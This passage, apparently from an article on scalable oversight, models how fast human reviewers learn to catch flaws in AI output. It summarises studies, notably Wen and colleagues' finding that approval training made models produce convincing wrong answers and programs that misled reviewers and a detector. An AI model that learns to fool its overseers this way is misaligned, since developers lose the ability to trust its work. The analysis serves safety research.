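Reviewers could offset this by learning to catch the hard flaws. Suppose that each labelled example, meaning a flaw whose nature the reviewer learns, closes 5% of the gap between the reviewer's catch rate for that kind of flaw and a ceiling of 90%. Starting from 20%, the catch rate after n examples is

catch rate = 90% − 70% × 0.95ⁿ

The 5% is a guess, although participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment improved at roughly that pace on a much simpler task.

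In the first round above, reviewers caught 20 hard flaws. If one person studies all 20 before the next round, the catch rate for hard flaws rises to 65%, and the overall rate in the second round is 68% instead of 28%. But if ten people divide the work and don't share what they find, each sees only two examples, so they catch 27% of the hard flaws and the overall rate is 34%.

New kinds of flaw may also keep replacing old ones. In the next table, reviewers start at 20% with each new kind, which disappears after a given number of labelled examples.

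| Labelled examples before the flaw is replaced | Catch rate just before it disappears | Average catch rate while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% |
| 5 | 36% | 27% |
| 20 | 65% | 45% |
| 50 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 90% | 76% |

The reviewers learn equally fast in every row, but they get fewer examples while their knowledge is still useful if the generator changes quickly. People who would do very well against a slow-changing generator can therefore fail against a fast-changing one.

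The reviewer of AI output who encounters 2.5 serious flaws a year would be near the top of the table. If a new model with new flaws arrives every six months, this reviewer encounters only one or two flaws from each version. Selective feedback makes this worse, because if reviewers catch a kind of flaw 20% of the time, they get only one labelled example for every five flaws of that kind. They get plenty of examples of easy flaws, but developers are about to remove those.

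### Training a model on human approval

A developer can also use reviewers' judgments to train the generator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the generator's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this process can reward both.

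Wen and colleagues tested this danger in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and ten students to judge programs, and compared outputs from before and after the training. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and did not know which version of the model had produced it.

| Task and source of the training signal | Reviewers' judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers caught |
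|---|---|---|
| Answers, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Answers, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests per program | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Reviewers approved more of the trained models' work, although it was hardly more often correct. With the first training signal, they did worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on answers both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs after training.

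The training used other people's ratings for the answers and the two simplest tests of each program as a stand-in for human judgment, so it did not respond to these particular reviewers. The reviewers had no chance to adapt either. After some warm-up examples, they saw each question only once, and they got no feedback on what they had missed in one version before judging the next. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when only the generator learns.

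Chandna and colleagues argue that the training was too unrealistic to show what ordinary training does. The software cut the passages so short that the model didn't have enough text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. To separate the effects of the two changes, they then kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages. The model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose, so the original result seems to depend on the older model or some other detail as well as on the shortened passages. They report that the original researchers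 defend the limited information as realistic, because people often judge work without being able to check everything.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the reviewers were still worse at judging the trained models' output. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming experiment, and they still consider the general risk plausible. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when whoever supplies the ratings cannot check the facts. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled reviewers far less often.

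This gives developers a reason to teach their reviewers, who would then catch more flaws and provide a better training signal. But it is still unclear whether reviewers can learn fast enough. Researchers could test this by training a model in several rounds and, after each round, showing half of the reviewers which errors they had missed. If the catch rate would otherwise fall to 35%, as it did for one set of answers, each group would need to judge about 170 wrong answers to show reliably that feedback had kept it at 50%.

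### Sharing what reviewers find

One reply to these worries is that reviewers don't have to learn alone. In Guo and colleagues' study, five people each examined 100 images from one generator and recorded the faults. The researchers turned those notes into videos of one to three minutes with five practice questions, and people who had never studied the images improved by 8 to 14 points on single faces. A company could do the same for each new AI model by having a few experts study its errors before everyone else starts reviewing its work.

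In the calculation above, 40 reviewers who each encounter 1.25 flaws from every version of a model would have 50 examples between them. Their average catch rate would be 64% if they learned as much from a colleague's example as from their own. If they learned only a fifth as much from a colleague's example, the rate would be about 35%.

Reviewers can also combine their judgments, but the evidence that this helps with AI-generated faces is mixed. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which pooling several people's answers improved detection and another in which it did not help ordinary observers. Pooling works best when people make different mistakes, and it cannot help much if a convincing fake fools nearly everyone. Publishing what reviewers have learned also carries a risk. Rehman and colleagues point out that developers could use the same training material to improve their generators.

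### Better tools

Automated detectors improve too, but they have a similar weakness. Both Guo and colleagues and Rehman and colleagues report that detectors often do worse on images from generators they were not trained on. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it was little better than guessing on programs from the model trained for approval. A detector can learn quickly from thousands of labelled examples, and every copy benefits, but somebody still has to supply the labels.

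Guo and colleagues suggest giving people an authentic picture for comparison, which would not require them to know a generator's faults. Before the lesson, participants were more accurate when they saw a real face beside a fake than when they judged single images, for four of the five generators. But choosing between two items is easier than judging one, even if the comparison reveals nothing new. Under signal detection theory, an unbiased person who is right about 75% of single images should be right about 83% of pairs. In one of the GPT-5 groups, accuracy was 75% on single images and 81% on pairs, so the format alone could explain the gain. Outside the laboratory, people also seldom know that exactly one of two pictures is fake.

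### Checks that stay out of training

A developer can protect some checks by never using their results to train the model. Training then cannot directly favour errors that pass them. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers' approval of the programming model's work rose by 14 percentage points. The researchers knew that the model had hardly improved only because they also ran a larger set of tests, about 34 per program, that people had written without a time limit. A growing gap between approval and the results of such a check is a warning that reviewers are falling behind.

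Such a check slowly loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and the check measures each one's accuracy with a typical error of two percentage points. The version with the highest score will look nearly four points better than it is. Fixing the flaws that a reserved check reveals creates the same problem, because the check then helps shape the model. Leaving known flaws unfixed would be worse, so the developer has to fix them and keep writing new checks. That requires people who can still recognise flaws that earlier reviewers missed.
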